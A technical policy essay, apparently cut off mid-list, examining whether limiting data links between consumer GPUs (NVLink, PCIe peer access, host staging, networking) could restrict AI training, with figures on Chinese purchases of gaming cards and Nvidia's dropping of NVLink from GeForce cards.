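# Limiting multi-GPU scaling of consumer graphics cards as a governance tool

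## How graphics cards exchange data, and what a cap would limit

A graphics card is a circuit board that carries a processor, called a graphics processing unit or GPU, and its own fast memory. Manufacturers designed the first ones to draw images for computer games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training a neural network takes the same kind of arithmetic, and AI developers now do nearly all their training on GPUs or similar chips. Nvidia, the largest maker, sells GeForce consumer cards for gaming and personal computers, and data-centre cards, such as the A100 and the H100, for servers.

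Training the largest models takes thousands of cards, which have to exchange data constantly. Governments might therefore be able to influence who can train powerful AI by limiting how well consumer cards work together, while leaving each card as fast as it is now. Nvidia has already made product choices with a similar effect, though it has never presented them as governance. It left the connector for NVLink, its dedicated high-speed link between graphics processors, off the RTX 4090, the top GeForce card of 2022, and did not support direct memory access between those cards. An open-source driver patch enabled that access in 2024. Whether a deliberate limit could do better depends on what data the cards exchange, by which route, and how much of it they can do without.

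### Why training takes several cards

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardware this requires. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB. Training also needs memory for the gradients (one correction per parameter, computed from the latest batch of text), the running records of the optimiser that applies those corrections, and the activations (intermediate results passed from layer to layer). The total is often four to ten times the size of the model, or 800 GB to 2 TB here.

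The RTX 3090, the top GeForce card of 2020, has 24 GB of memory. By the same ratios, one card could train a model of roughly one to three billion parameters, and just holding the 100-billion-parameter model would take between 34 and 84 cards. Developers can loosen these limits by storing numbers in fewer bits, recomputing activations instead of keeping them, or swapping parameters between the card and the computer's main memory, an option Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) mention in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*.

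Swapping doesn't shorten training time. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take 288 years to train on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre card that was already old when they wrote. Newer cards are much faster, but one card is still too slow to train a large model. On an L40S, a data-centre card with 48 GB, Avesani and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 at about 105,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. They assumed a tenth of that speed for a model ten times larger, with 1.3 billion parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would take more than three years.

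### What the cards send each other

Developers split the work in three ways and usually combine them. Avesani and colleagues compare the three on a small reference model with 128 million parameters in 12 layers.

In data parallelism, each card holds the whole model and trains on its own share of the data. Before each update, the cards add up their gradients so every copy changes in the same way. The gradient has one value per parameter, so the message is as big as the model, at 256 MB for the reference model and 20 GB for a model of ten billion parameters. Eight cards running at the measured speed of the L40S exchange gradients roughly every 0.6 seconds. Developers can lengthen this interval by processing more text between updates. Low-communication training lengthens it much further by having groups of cards train separately for many steps between synchronisations.

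Engineers call this operation an all-reduce. It sums a set of values across all cards and gives each card the result. Suppose card A holds the gradient (1, 3, 0, 2) and card B holds (5, −1, 4, 2). A sends the second half of its list to B, while B sends its first half to A. Each adds what it receives to its own numbers, so A now has the finished first half, (6, 2), and B has the finished second half, (4, 4). They swap the finished halves, and both hold (6, 2, 4, 4). Each card divides these by two to get the average gradient, which it uses to update its copy of the model. Each card has sent four numbers, as many as the gradient contains.

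With more cards, the same scheme runs around a ring. If there are *p* cards and the gradient has size *M*, each card sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*. With eight cards, each sends 1.75*M*, compared with 7*M* if every card sent its whole gradient to every other. The ring takes 2(*p* − 1) rounds, or 14 for eight cards, and each round has a fixed start-up delay. This delay dominates for small messages, so software libraries often arrange the cards in a tree instead, which needs about six rounds for eight cards. The designer of a cap should consider both bandwidth and delay, since reducing bandwidth mainly slows large messages and lengthening the delay mainly slows small ones.

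Pipeline parallelism gives each card a run of consecutive layers. Each card passes its activations to the next card, and the gradients come back the other way. In the reference model, 50 MB cross each boundary in each direction for every mini-batch of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Only neighbouring cards exchange data. The drawback is that the last card has nothing to do until the first ones finish. Narayanan and colleagues put the idle time at (*p* − 1)/*m* of the ideal computing time, where *p* is the number of cards in the chain and *m* is the number of pieces the batch is cut into. With eight cards and 32 pieces, that is about 22 per cent.

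Tensor parallelism splits each layer across cards, so no card can finish a layer without partial results from the others. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, each over the same 50 MB of activations. With the computing times that Avesani and colleagues assume for eight cards, there would be one all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass.

The three methods can be compared on the same job, one update of the reference model using 524,288 tokens, or 16 mini-batches. With data parallelism, eight cards perform a single all-reduce over 256 MB. As a pipeline, they send about 1.6 GB across each boundary. With tensor parallelism, they perform 768 all-reduces over a total of 39 GB, about 150 times the volume of data parallelism. The gap narrows as models grow, because the parameter count rises roughly with the square of a layer's width, while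 activations rise only in proportion to it. Recomputing activations to save memory further increases the data sent under tensor parallelism. The formula in *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) then counts six all-reduces per layer instead of four. For the reference model, this means each card sends 6.4 GB per mini-batch, compared with 4.2 GB without recomputation.

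Large developers arrange their clusters accordingly. Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, using tensor parallelism inside each server, where NVLink joins the cards, and pipeline parallelism between servers. Poor combinations of the two reduced throughput by up to half, even with fast networks. A cap on the links inside one computer would therefore affect tensor parallelism most, and would matter less to developers who can do without it. One alternative is a sharding scheme such as ZeRO-3, which spreads the parameters across the cards of a data-parallel group. The group can then hold a model too large for any single card, with about 1.5 times the traffic of plain data parallelism.

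Running a trained model across several cards creates the same kinds of traffic as training one. In *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025), which compared Llama models across four cards, tensor parallelism again moved the most data and pipeline parallelism the least. A cap aimed at training would therefore also slow large models for some people who only want to run them at home.

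### Four routes between two cards

Take one 50 MB block of activations that has to get from card A to card B. There are four ways to send it.

Over NVLink, the block moves from A's memory to B's across a dedicated link, bypassing the cards' slots and the computer's main memory. Nvidia's white paper on the chip inside the RTX 3090 lists four links of about 14 GB/s each, for 56.25 GB/s in each direction and 112.5 GB/s in total. Current data-centre links are much faster. Nvidia gives 1,800 GB/s per GPU for its Blackwell generation and a preliminary 3,600 GB/s for Rubin. Both figures combine the two directions, so the block travels at half those rates.

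The second route is peer-to-peer access (P2P) over PCIe, the standard slot and bus that connects a card to the rest of the computer. Card A sends the block out through its slot, and a switch or the main processor's PCIe controller forwards it straight into B's memory. Published PCIe speeds can differ by a factor of two because some count one direction and others count both. PCI-SIG, the industry group that writes the standard, advertised PCIe 5.0 in 2019 with "up to 128 GB/s" for a full-width slot of 16 lanes, which is the sum of both directions. An analyst quoted in the same release gave the one-way figures, 32 GB/s for PCIe 4.0 and 64 GB/s for 5.0. *PCI-SIG Finalizes PCIe 5.0 Specification* (Smith, 2019) gives the same 64 GB/s for 5.0. Nvidia's white paper credits PCIe 4.0 with 64 GB/s, which makes sense only as a two-way total. A bandwidth threshold therefore has to state whether it counts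 one direction or both, or the same slot could pass under one reading and fail under the other. Avesani and colleagues estimate that protocol overhead adds roughly 5 to 10 per cent to the traffic.

In host staging, card A copies the block into a buffer in the computer's main memory, and card B copies it out. The data therefore crosses PCIe twice and shares main memory with everything else the computer is doing. If the second copy waits for the first, the transfer takes twice as long as P2P. Software can cut the block into pieces and overlap the copies, which recovers part of the lost time. According to Nvidia's manual page *Environment Variables*, NCCL, the library that carries out all-reduces on Nvidia cards, uses host memory to move data between devices when P2P is unavailable. If that path is also disabled, NCCL uses the network.

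Cards in different nodes also exchange data over the network, a node being one computer in a cluster. The block goes from card A to a network adapter, across cables and switches to the adapter in the other computer, and on to card B. In data centres the adapter can read the card's memory directly, a technique Nvidia calls GPUDirect RDMA. Without it, the block passes through main memory in both computers. Network makers quote speeds in bits, with eight bits to the byte. StorageReview lists an 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) adapter for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra racks, while the 10 Gb/s Ethernet of a well-equipped office carries 1.25 GB/s.

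| Route | Nominal rate, one direction | Time for a 50 MB block |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, Rubin (preliminary) | 1,800 GB/s | 0.03 ms |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 900 GB/s | 0.06 ms |
| NVLink, RTX 3090 | 56 GB/s | 0.9 ms |
| P2P, PCIe 5.0 | 64 GB/s | 0.8 ms |
| P2P, PCIe 4.0 | 32 GB/s | 1.6 ms |
| Host staging, PCIe 5.0, copies in turn | 32 GB/s | 1.6 ms |
| Host staging, PCIe 4.0, copies in turn | 16 GB/s | 3.1 ms |
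| Network, 800 Gb/s adapter | 100 GB/s | 0.5 ms |
| Network, 10 Gb/s Ethernet | 1.25 GB/s | 40 ms |

The times are data size divided by bandwidth and ignore delays and congestion, so real transfers take longer. With tensor parallelism on eight cards, each card sends 1.75 blocks per all-reduce. This takes 2.8 milliseconds over PCIe 4.0 and 0.1 milliseconds over Blackwell's NVLink, compared with 1.5 milliseconds of computing between all-reduces. The reference model is an unfavourable case because splitting a small model across eight cards leaves each card little to compute. Measured slowdowns can be smaller or larger, depending on the model.

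The relative speed of the routes also changes over time. A PCIe 5.0 slot has more nominal bandwidth than the NVLink on Nvidia's best consumer card in 2020, and Avesani and colleagues give about 128 GB/s for PCIe 6.0. A cap that only removed the dedicated link would become less effective with each new generation of slot. Closing a route slows the traffic but leaves the cards connected, because the software falls back to the next route.

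### Consumer cards and data-centre cards

Memory separates consumer cards from data-centre cards more cleanly than raw arithmetic speed does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* lists 35.7 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second for the RTX 3090 and 19.5 trillion for the A100, its data-centre contemporary. The A100 has more of the tensor cores that do the matrix arithmetic in training, so these figures overstate the RTX 3090's relative speed for training. The same table lists 40 GB of memory for the A100 and 24 GB for the RTX 3090, and Tom's Hardware reports 288 GB for each of the newer Rubin data-centre GPUs.

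Consumer and data-center GPUs differ most in how they are linked. NVLink could join at most two RTX 3090 consumer cards. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs, and each can exchange data with any other at full speed, so a developer can program the rack almost as a single processor.

The next layer is the driver, the software through which the computer controls the card. Nvidia describes GPUDirect, the family of techniques that includes P2P and direct access for network adapters, as a product for its data-centre GPUs. P2P works on "compatible devices", and Nvidia decides which those are. In the February 2025 version of the driver licence, Nvidia permits the use of GeForce software only on GeForce or Titan cards that the customer owns, and states that it is "not licensed for datacenter deployment". TechPowerUp reported the data-centre restriction in *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment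 in Data Centers* (2017), when it still had an exception for blockchain processing. The restriction is contractual, and nothing in the card enforces it.

TechPowerUp read the clause as a way to push data centres towards Nvidia's more expensive cards. That reading fits the prices, since AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 30 Series* lists the RTX 3070 at $499, while data-centre cards sell for thousands of dollars. Nvidia thus had a commercial reason to limit how well consumer cards work together, apart from any public purpose. The same price gap is a concern for regulators, because a buyer who cannot get or afford data-centre cards may try to use many cheap consumer cards instead.

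### What a cap is, and what its designer has to settle

An aggregation cap limits how fast cards can exchange data to work as one system, or how many cards can do so. It can apply to any of the four routes, and can be set in the hardware, in the driver or by a legal threshold that the manufacturer has to meet. It doesn't reduce the speed of a single card. The network is harder to cap than the other routes because the card's manufacturer controls the connector and the driver, but the buyer can choose any adapter and cable.

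A per-card governance feature is a control built into each card. Examples are a renewable licence without which the card stops working, a check on the card's location, and attestation, which gives an outsider proof of the card's hardware and the software it is running. Such a feature works on a single card in a desktop computer as well as on a thousand in a warehouse.

Anyone who designs a cap, or has to judge one, needs answers to these questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

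1. Which training runs should the cap prevent, and could clusters of consumer cards carry them out in the first place?
2. If the limit sits in the hardware, as with the missing NVLink connector, how much does it take away?
3. If it sits in the driver, can it survive users who rewrite the driver?
4. How much slower does training become without the fast links?
5. Does the slowdown persist when developers spread the work over many machines and synchronise rarely?
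6. How should a law express the limit, so that manufacturers cannot satisfy the number and defeat the purpose?
7. What training does the cap miss, and which gamers, researchers and small firms bear its cost?
8. Would a control built into each card achieve more?

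## Setting the target: what clusters of consumer cards could train

Whether an aggregation cap works depends on what it is meant to prevent. Three aims seem plausible. The most ambitious is to stop anyone from training a frontier model, one that matches the best current systems, on consumer cards. A more modest aim is to slow mid-sized training, which falls short of the frontier but can still produce a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. A cap might also aim to stop large-scale serving, where a company runs finished models for many users at once.

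All three assume that people can build useful AI clusters from consumer cards. Most of the evidence comes from China, where developers have more reason than anyone else to try because US export rules restrict the sale of data-centre cards there and largely exempt consumer cards.

### The stockpiling study

Erich Grunewald examined this possibility before GPT-5 came out, in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He simulated how many high-end consumer cards a Chinese buyer could stockpile by 2035 if it wanted as many as possible. He also reviewed the literature and interviewed experts on distributed computing to judge how well the cards would handle large AI jobs.

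Grunewald ran three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyer imports cards legally and limits its purchases to avoid provoking stricter controls. He thought this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on consumer cards stays much the same. In the massive investment scenario, the buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. He considered this implausible because imports on that scale would probably make the US government step in, so he treated it as an upper bound. In the improved enforcement scenario, the buyer has less access to the legal market and has to get some cards from smugglers.

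A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. High-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre cards and gave three to six times as much nominal computing speed per dollar. However, Grunewald estimated that a data-centre card would train large models about three times as fast as a consumer card in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035.

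On these numbers, a stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly. Within five years it could train a model using as much computing power as Grunewald expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. The stockpile would still trail the frontier, and would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power he expected China to get from its own chips. He concluded that a major stockpiling effort would depend largely on how well China's chip industry did.

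Grunewald attributed the consumer cards' slower training mainly to their lower computing speed and memory bandwidth. He did not name slow links between cards as a main cause, so if he is right, a cap would add to the handicap he estimated. He also saw practical problems with drivers, the shape of the cards and the lack of warranty support in data centres, but thought a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

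Grunewald addressed five of his eleven recommendations to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs the export controls. He advised it to monitor the flow of consumer cards, refuse licence exceptions to blacklisted companies and for future cards that suit large AI jobs, and require sellers to check their customers. He also advised it to keep the legal distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now, because he knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. Separately, he suggested that manufacturers find technical ways to make consumer cards more distinct from data-centre cards. An aggregation cap would be one way to do this, but chip designers could try to get around it too.

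### Matching 10,000 H100s

Suppose a developer wants the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It rates the RTX 4090 at about 330 trillion and the RTX 5090, its top consumer card of 2025, at about 419 trillion. The developer would therefore need about 30,000 RTX 4090s or 24,000 RTX 5090s to match the cluster's nominal speed.

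The RTX 4090's rating can be checked against US export rules. Jarred Walton reported that the card met or exceeded the 2023 limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. That implies a speed of at least 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second (4,800 / 16).

Matching an H100 depends on memory as well as speed. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, an RTX 4090 has 24 GB and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The rate at which a card reads its own memory also matters. *dont move the data* lists 3,350 GB/s for the H100, and Galaxus' *Are AI companies buying gaming graphics cards by the pallet now?* (2026) gives 1,792 GB/s for the RTX 5090. The RTX 4090 reads at 1,008 GB/s.

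| What has to match 10,000 H100s | RTX 4090s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal 16-bit speed | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Total memory | 33,000 | 25,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 33,000 | 19,000 |
| Training speed, at Grunewald's ratio for 2025 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Grunewald's ratio of three to one gives 30,000 consumer cards of either type, and his ratio for 2035 would give 50,000. The ratio already includes the cards' lower nominal speed, so multiplying it by the nominal gap, which would give 90,000 RTX 4090s, would count that difference twice.

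With eight cards in each computer, 30,000 consumer cards fill 3,750 machines, while the H100s fill 1,250. The fast links inside each consumer machine therefore connect only about a third as much computing power as those inside an H100 machine, so more of the work has to be coordinated over the network, the connection that a card's manufacturer is least able to restrict.

These ratios depend on which data-centre card the developer wants to match. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the B200, the H100's successor, at about 2.5 H100s. By that estimate, one B200 is nominally as fast as between five and six RTX 5090s. Training speed may not follow nominal speed exactly, but the gap seems to be widening faster than Grunewald forecast.

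### What buyers have done since

Later reporting supports Grunewald's premise that Chinese developers were already using consumer cards. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that factories and workshops were stripping thousands of Nvidia gaming cards a month and mounting the parts on new boards. According to the summary in China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*, industry experts named slow links between chips as a reason why adding more cards doesn't make up for the cards' weaknesses. That view is more encouraging than Grunewald's for someone designing a cap. *Whack-a-Chip*, a 2024 paper critical of export controls on hardware, also cites reports of RTX 3090s and 4090s in Chinese AI work.

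The conversions now look more industrial. In 2026 the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC published footage of a Chinese plant where workers take new RTX 5090s apart and move the processors and memory chips onto compact boards, so that more cards fit in one server. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* guessed that such factories convert thousands of cards a day. Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* cautioned that the number of cards was unknown and that nobody had independently verified all the details. Galaxus suspected that one of HKEPC's photographs of stacked cards was AI-generated, but thought another looked authentic.

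Grunewald also cited news reports of workshops fitting consumer cards with more memory. The plant in the footage seems to leave the memory at 32 GB. The Russian site iXBT, in *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), described RTX 5090s with 64 or 96 GB as rumours. Buyers may soon be able to get more memory from Nvidia itself. Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* describes a card for professional desktop computers with as many computing cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of memory. A cap that covered only cards sold for gaming would not apply to it.

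Purchases are well ahead of what the study expected. *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million of these cards in 2026, mostly RTX Pro 6000Ds, RTX Pro 5000s and RTX 5090s. Grunewald had expected hundreds of thousands to millions over ten years. The comparison is loose, because two of the three models are workstation cards and many companies share the total. However, he had also expected growing domestic production to weaken demand for consumer cards. Chinese output of AI chips more than doubled in 2026, to about 3.5 million, but demand still exceeded 5 million.

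Politics has slowed this trade on both the selling and buying sides. The RTX 5090 isn't officially on sale in China, and how so many get there is unclear. Income Magazine's *China le-a spus companiilor sale de tehnologie să nu mai cumpere* reports that China's internet regulator told companies in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. A year later, the Financial Times listed the card among the products Chinese companies were buying.

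Supply is also tight. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, and Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the quantities requested, according to Reuters' sources, cited in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had halted production of the RTX 5090. Jeff Fisher, an Nvidia vice-president, denied this but admitted to supply constraints, according to Playtech.

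The price advantage of consumer cards has shrunk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, lists two deals that work out at about $25,000 per H100. At its launch price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 cost less than a tenth of that, as Grunewald wrote. By autumn 2026 the cheapest in US shops cost between $7,199 and $8,500, so three of them cost about as much as one H100. Prices are different in China, where refitted server versions of the RTX 5090 were offered on marketplaces for about $4,150 before the latest price rises, according to GSMinfo's *Китайські майстри переробляють ігрові RTX 50-ї серії під сервери*. A smuggled H100 could cost about $50,000, judging by one deal in Epoch AI's list, though that price may include the server around it.

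Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If a consumer card is worth a third of an H100, the million cards bought in 2026 would be equivalent to about 330,000 H100s, or half that median. ChinaTalk put all the AI computing power available to China, including capacity rented abroad but not consumer cards, at about 2.8 million H100s, so the new cards would add about 12 per cent.

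Frontier training runs have since grown. Grunewald wrote that developers typically trained cutting-edge models on tens of thousands of data-centre cards. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts leading US training runs at about 100,000 cards. It argues that national totals of computing power matter less than whether China can concentrate enough in one place. If so, a cap at least targets the right thing, since it makes cards harder to combine but does not reduce their number.

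### How strong the cap would have to be

The conversion gives a simple way to set a target. A developer who wants to match the training speed of a given number of H100s needs three times as many consumer cards, multiplied by the factor by which the cap slows training. The table is based on the assumption that training speeds up in proportion to the number of cards. Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, so the true numbers would be higher.

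| Run to match | No cap | Cap doubles training time | Cap makes training five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3,000 cards | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 H100s | 30,000 cards | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| 100,000 H100s | 300,000 cards | 600,000 | 1.5 million |

**Frontier training.** Even without a cap, a frontier run on consumer cards is barely feasible. Matching 100,000 H100s takes 300,000 cards, and matching 100,000 B200s takes some 750,000 RTX 4090s. A cap that made training take slightly more than three times as long would push even the smaller figure above the total that Chinese companies reportedly bought in 2026. The difficulty is that 300,000 cards would sit in about 37,500 computers, and the slowdown has to hold even if developers arrange the work to send little data over the capped links or spend more on the network. It also isn't clear that anyone is planning such a run.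 None of the reports above describes a frontier model trained on consumer cards, and smuggling data-centre cards or renting them abroad looks easier.

A cap could not realistically prevent mid-sized training, but it could make consumer cards a bad buy for it. Even a tenfold slowdown would only raise the 10,000-H100 case to 300,000 cards, and a developer could instead accept a longer run. Counting the cards alone, the three RTX 5090s needed to replace an H100 cost about $6,000 at the launch price, against $25,000 for the H100, so the cap would have to slow training about fourfold to cancel the advantage. Comparing refitted cards at $4,150 with smuggled H100s at $50,000 gives about the same answer. At the US prices of autumn 2026, consumer cards have almost no advantage over a $25,000 H100 even without a cap. A fourfold slowdown is therefore a reasonable target for ordinary market conditions,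 and slightly less would be enough, since three times as many cards also need more computers and electricity.

A cap that works only temporarily could still help slow mid-sized training. Nvidia once sold versions of several RTX 30 cards that throttled mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum but not games. According to Galaxus, users had largely bypassed the limit by 2022, but it made the cards less attractive to large miners for almost a year. A year's delay would be much less useful if the aim were to keep frontier training off consumer cards for good.

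**Large-scale serving.** Most buyers seem to want the cards for serving. Reuters's sources said that Chinese companies would use the RTX Pro 5500 primarily to run trained models, and the Financial Times described work such as prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt before it starts to answer. Consumer cards are good at serving. Peck reported in *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* that clusters of RTX 4090s reached 62 to 78 per cent of the throughput of H100 hardware. The company behind the research, io.net, has an interest in the result because it sells access to decentralised GPU clusters.

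Serving is also the use that a cap would limit least. Requests from different users are independent, so a thousand cards that each hold a whole model can serve a thousand users without exchanging any data. Cards need to exchange data only when the model is too big for one of them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs three RTX 5090s but fits on a single RTX Pro 5500.

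Even then the traffic can be small. If the three cards work as a pipeline, each token crosses from one card to the next as a list of numbers, typically 8,192 in a model of this size, or 16 KB at two bytes each. At 10,000 tokens per second that is 0.16 GB/s, about one two-hundredth of what a PCIe 4.0 slot carries in one direction. Added delay would slow prefill less than it slows generation, because prefill sends tokens between cards in large batches, while generation produces them one at a time. To slow prefill, a bandwidth cap would have to hold the links between cards below about 0.16 GB/s, and a buyer could then bypass it with 10 Gb/s Ethernet, which carries about eight times as much.

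## Removing the physical link: SLI and NVLink on GeForce cards

A manufacturer can limit how well its cards work together by leaving out the parts that connect them. Nvidia did this gradually with its GeForce cards, restricting the connector to increasingly expensive models over several generations. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, had no connector.

### From SLI bridges to NVLink

Nvidia introduced SLI in 2004 to let graphics cards share the work of drawing a game. A player could add a second identical card and, at best, get almost twice the performance, according to Vortez's *NVIDIA to Transition SLI Support to Native Game Integrations*. A small connector called a bridge joined the cards, which could, for example, draw alternate frames. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Turing GeForce RTX Technology & Architecture*, the bridge carried only finished frames to the main card. Programs couldn't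 use it to read the other card's memory, so it didn't help with AI training.

The bridge was also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Turing Architecture Explored* gives its bandwidth as 1 GB/s for the original version and about 4 GB/s for the GTX 10 series. The faster version could support a 4K monitor at 60 frames a second, but not at 120.

With the RTX 20 series in 2018, Nvidia replaced the SLI bridge with NVLink, which it had developed for high-performance computing. According to Nvidia, each card could now read the other's memory directly, and the hardware sent each request to whichever card held the data. A program could therefore treat the two cards' memory as one larger pool. This benefited software written to use it, such as professional rendering and machine-learning programs. Guru3D's *NVLINK SLI / Overclocking Scanner and connectors* reported that for games, NVLink was just a much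 faster SLI bridge.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA SLI GeForce RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 2080 with NVLink Review* was probably mistaken in suggesting that Nvidia ran the link at 100 GB/s on a chip capable of 300 GB/s, which would have been an early speed cap on consumer cards. Nvidia's own description gives 100 GB/s, counting both directions, as the chip's total.

Nvidia did restrict the link in other ways. The link joined only two cards, with at least one empty slot between them for airflow. The original RTX 2070 had no connector, though the faster RTX 2070 Super of 2019 did. In the RTX 30 series of 2020, the RTX 3090 had the link and the RTX 3080 did not, although both used the same GA102 chip.

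The RTX 3090 and the RTX 3090 Ti, a faster version from 2022, were the last GeForce cards with NVLink. Forum posts conflict over the 3090 Ti, and a user in *NVLINK port support for RTX 3090 Ti, RTX 4080/4090*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, wrongly concluded that it had no NVLink port. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090 Ti Founders Edition Review* confirms that the card supports SLI, and Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090 Ti 24GB Founders Edition*, a workstation builder's product page, lists NVLink as its multi-GPU technology. Nvidia's page for both cards, *GeForce RTX 3090 Family*, also offers the NVLink bridge.

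| GeForce series | Dedicated link | Speed of link, one direction | Cards with the link | Speed of PCIe slot, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 10 (2016) | SLI bridge | about 4 GB/s | GTX 1070 and above | 16 GB/s |
| RTX 20 (2018) | NVLink | 25 or 50 GB/s | RTX 2070 Super and above | 16 GB/s |
| RTX 30 (2020) | NVLink | 56 GB/s | RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti | 32 GB/s |
| RTX 40 (2022) | none | – | none | 32 GB/s |
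| RTX 50 (2025) | none | – | none | 64 GB/s |

Even with two RTX 3090s and a bridge, the link didn't always work. In *GALAX 3090 with NVLINK not detected*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a user asked whether the only way to get NVLink running was to go back to an older motherboard. A reply said that the makers of V-Ray, a rendering program, require an SLI-ready motherboard.

### Why games stopped using two cards

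SLI needed separate work for almost every game. Nvidia's driver contained a profile for each one, which set how the cards split the drawing. In September 2020 Nvidia announced that it would stop adding profiles in January 2021. On the RTX 3090 and any later card with SLI, the feature would work only in games whose developers had built it in, according to Tom's Hardware's *The End of SLI As We Know It*. DirectX 12 and Vulkan, newer programming interfaces for graphics, allowed developers to do this, but few did. In its RTX 3090 Ti review, TechPowerUp considered support in games practically non-existent.

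PC Gamer's *Multi-GPU technology is not quite dead* lists the cost, the stuttering and performance that varied from game to game as reasons players lost interest. Tom's Hardware recalled in 2018 that budget-minded players had used SLI to match the speed of a more expensive card until Nvidia removed it from its cheaper models. That left people who could afford two of the top cards, a small audience for developers to serve.

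By 2022, Nvidia could drop the link from GeForce cards with little loss to gamers, and a regulator could require the same today with similarly little loss.

### What Huang said in September 2022

Just after the RTX 4090 launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters why the card lacked NVLink. According to Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090*, he said Nvidia had needed the chip's input-output area, which holds the circuits that carry signals on and off the chip, to fit in as much AI processing as it could. He added that the new chips, code-named Ada Lovelace, used PCIe Gen 5, which let cards exchange data directly at a speed he called "sufficiently fast".

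The claim about PCIe was wrong. TechPowerUp's *Jensen Confirms* (2022) reports that Nvidia, when asked, said the Ada chips do not support PCIe Gen 5. Only the power connector was Gen 5. Nvidia added that PCIe 4.0 had plenty of bandwidth for graphics and that the chips' large memory and caches reduced traffic through the slot. This is a reasonable defence of the RTX 4090 as a gaming card, but it doesn't address the needs of people who had used the link for AI. Nvidia didn't support direct access between RTX 4090s over PCIe either.

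Some evidence suggested that the link had survived in the hardware. TechPowerUp's *Alleged NVIDIA AD102 PCB Drawing Reveals NVLink is Here to Stay* (2022) covered a leaked drawing that showed an NVLink connector on a circuit board for the AD102, the largest Ada chip. After the launch, the overclocker Roman Hartung, known as der8auer, took apart a Gigabyte RTX 4090 and found a place for NVLink contacts on the board, but no copper there.

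Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* suggests two possible reasons for the traces. Gigabyte may have reused its RTX 3090 Ti board, since the AD102 has the same pin layout as the GA102, or Nvidia may have told Gigabyte too late that NVLink had been removed. The website VideoCardz checked pictures of boards from five other makers and found no such traces.

The chip's design data supports the same conclusion. Hackers stole data from Nvidia in February 2022, and excerpts appeared online. Months before the launch, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Ada Lovelace Leaked Specifications, Die Sizes, Architecture, Cost, And Performance Analysis* reported, based on these excerpts, that Nvidia had removed NVLink from the whole family of chips. The empty position on Gigabyte's board was most likely a leftover.

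### How much speed went with the link

The RTX 4090's PCIe 4.0 connection is little more than half as fast as the RTX 3090's NVLink. Huang's trade would have been fair if the card had used PCIe 5.0, which is slightly faster than that NVLink.

Removing NVLink considerably slows communication between two cards. Summing a 50 MB block of activations takes them about 0.9 milliseconds over the old NVLink, 1.6 milliseconds over PCIe 4.0 with direct access, and 3.1 milliseconds through main memory.

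Larger groups of cards lose less when NVLink is removed, because it only ever joined GeForce cards in pairs. If eight cards in one computer are linked in pairs and pass data around a simple ring, half the hops use NVLink and half use PCIe. Each round takes as long as its slowest hop, so NVLink saves no time.

The cards can do better by working in three stages:

1. The two cards in each pair split the block in half, and each sums one half over NVLink.
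2. Each card sums its half with the matching cards in the other three pairs, over PCIe.
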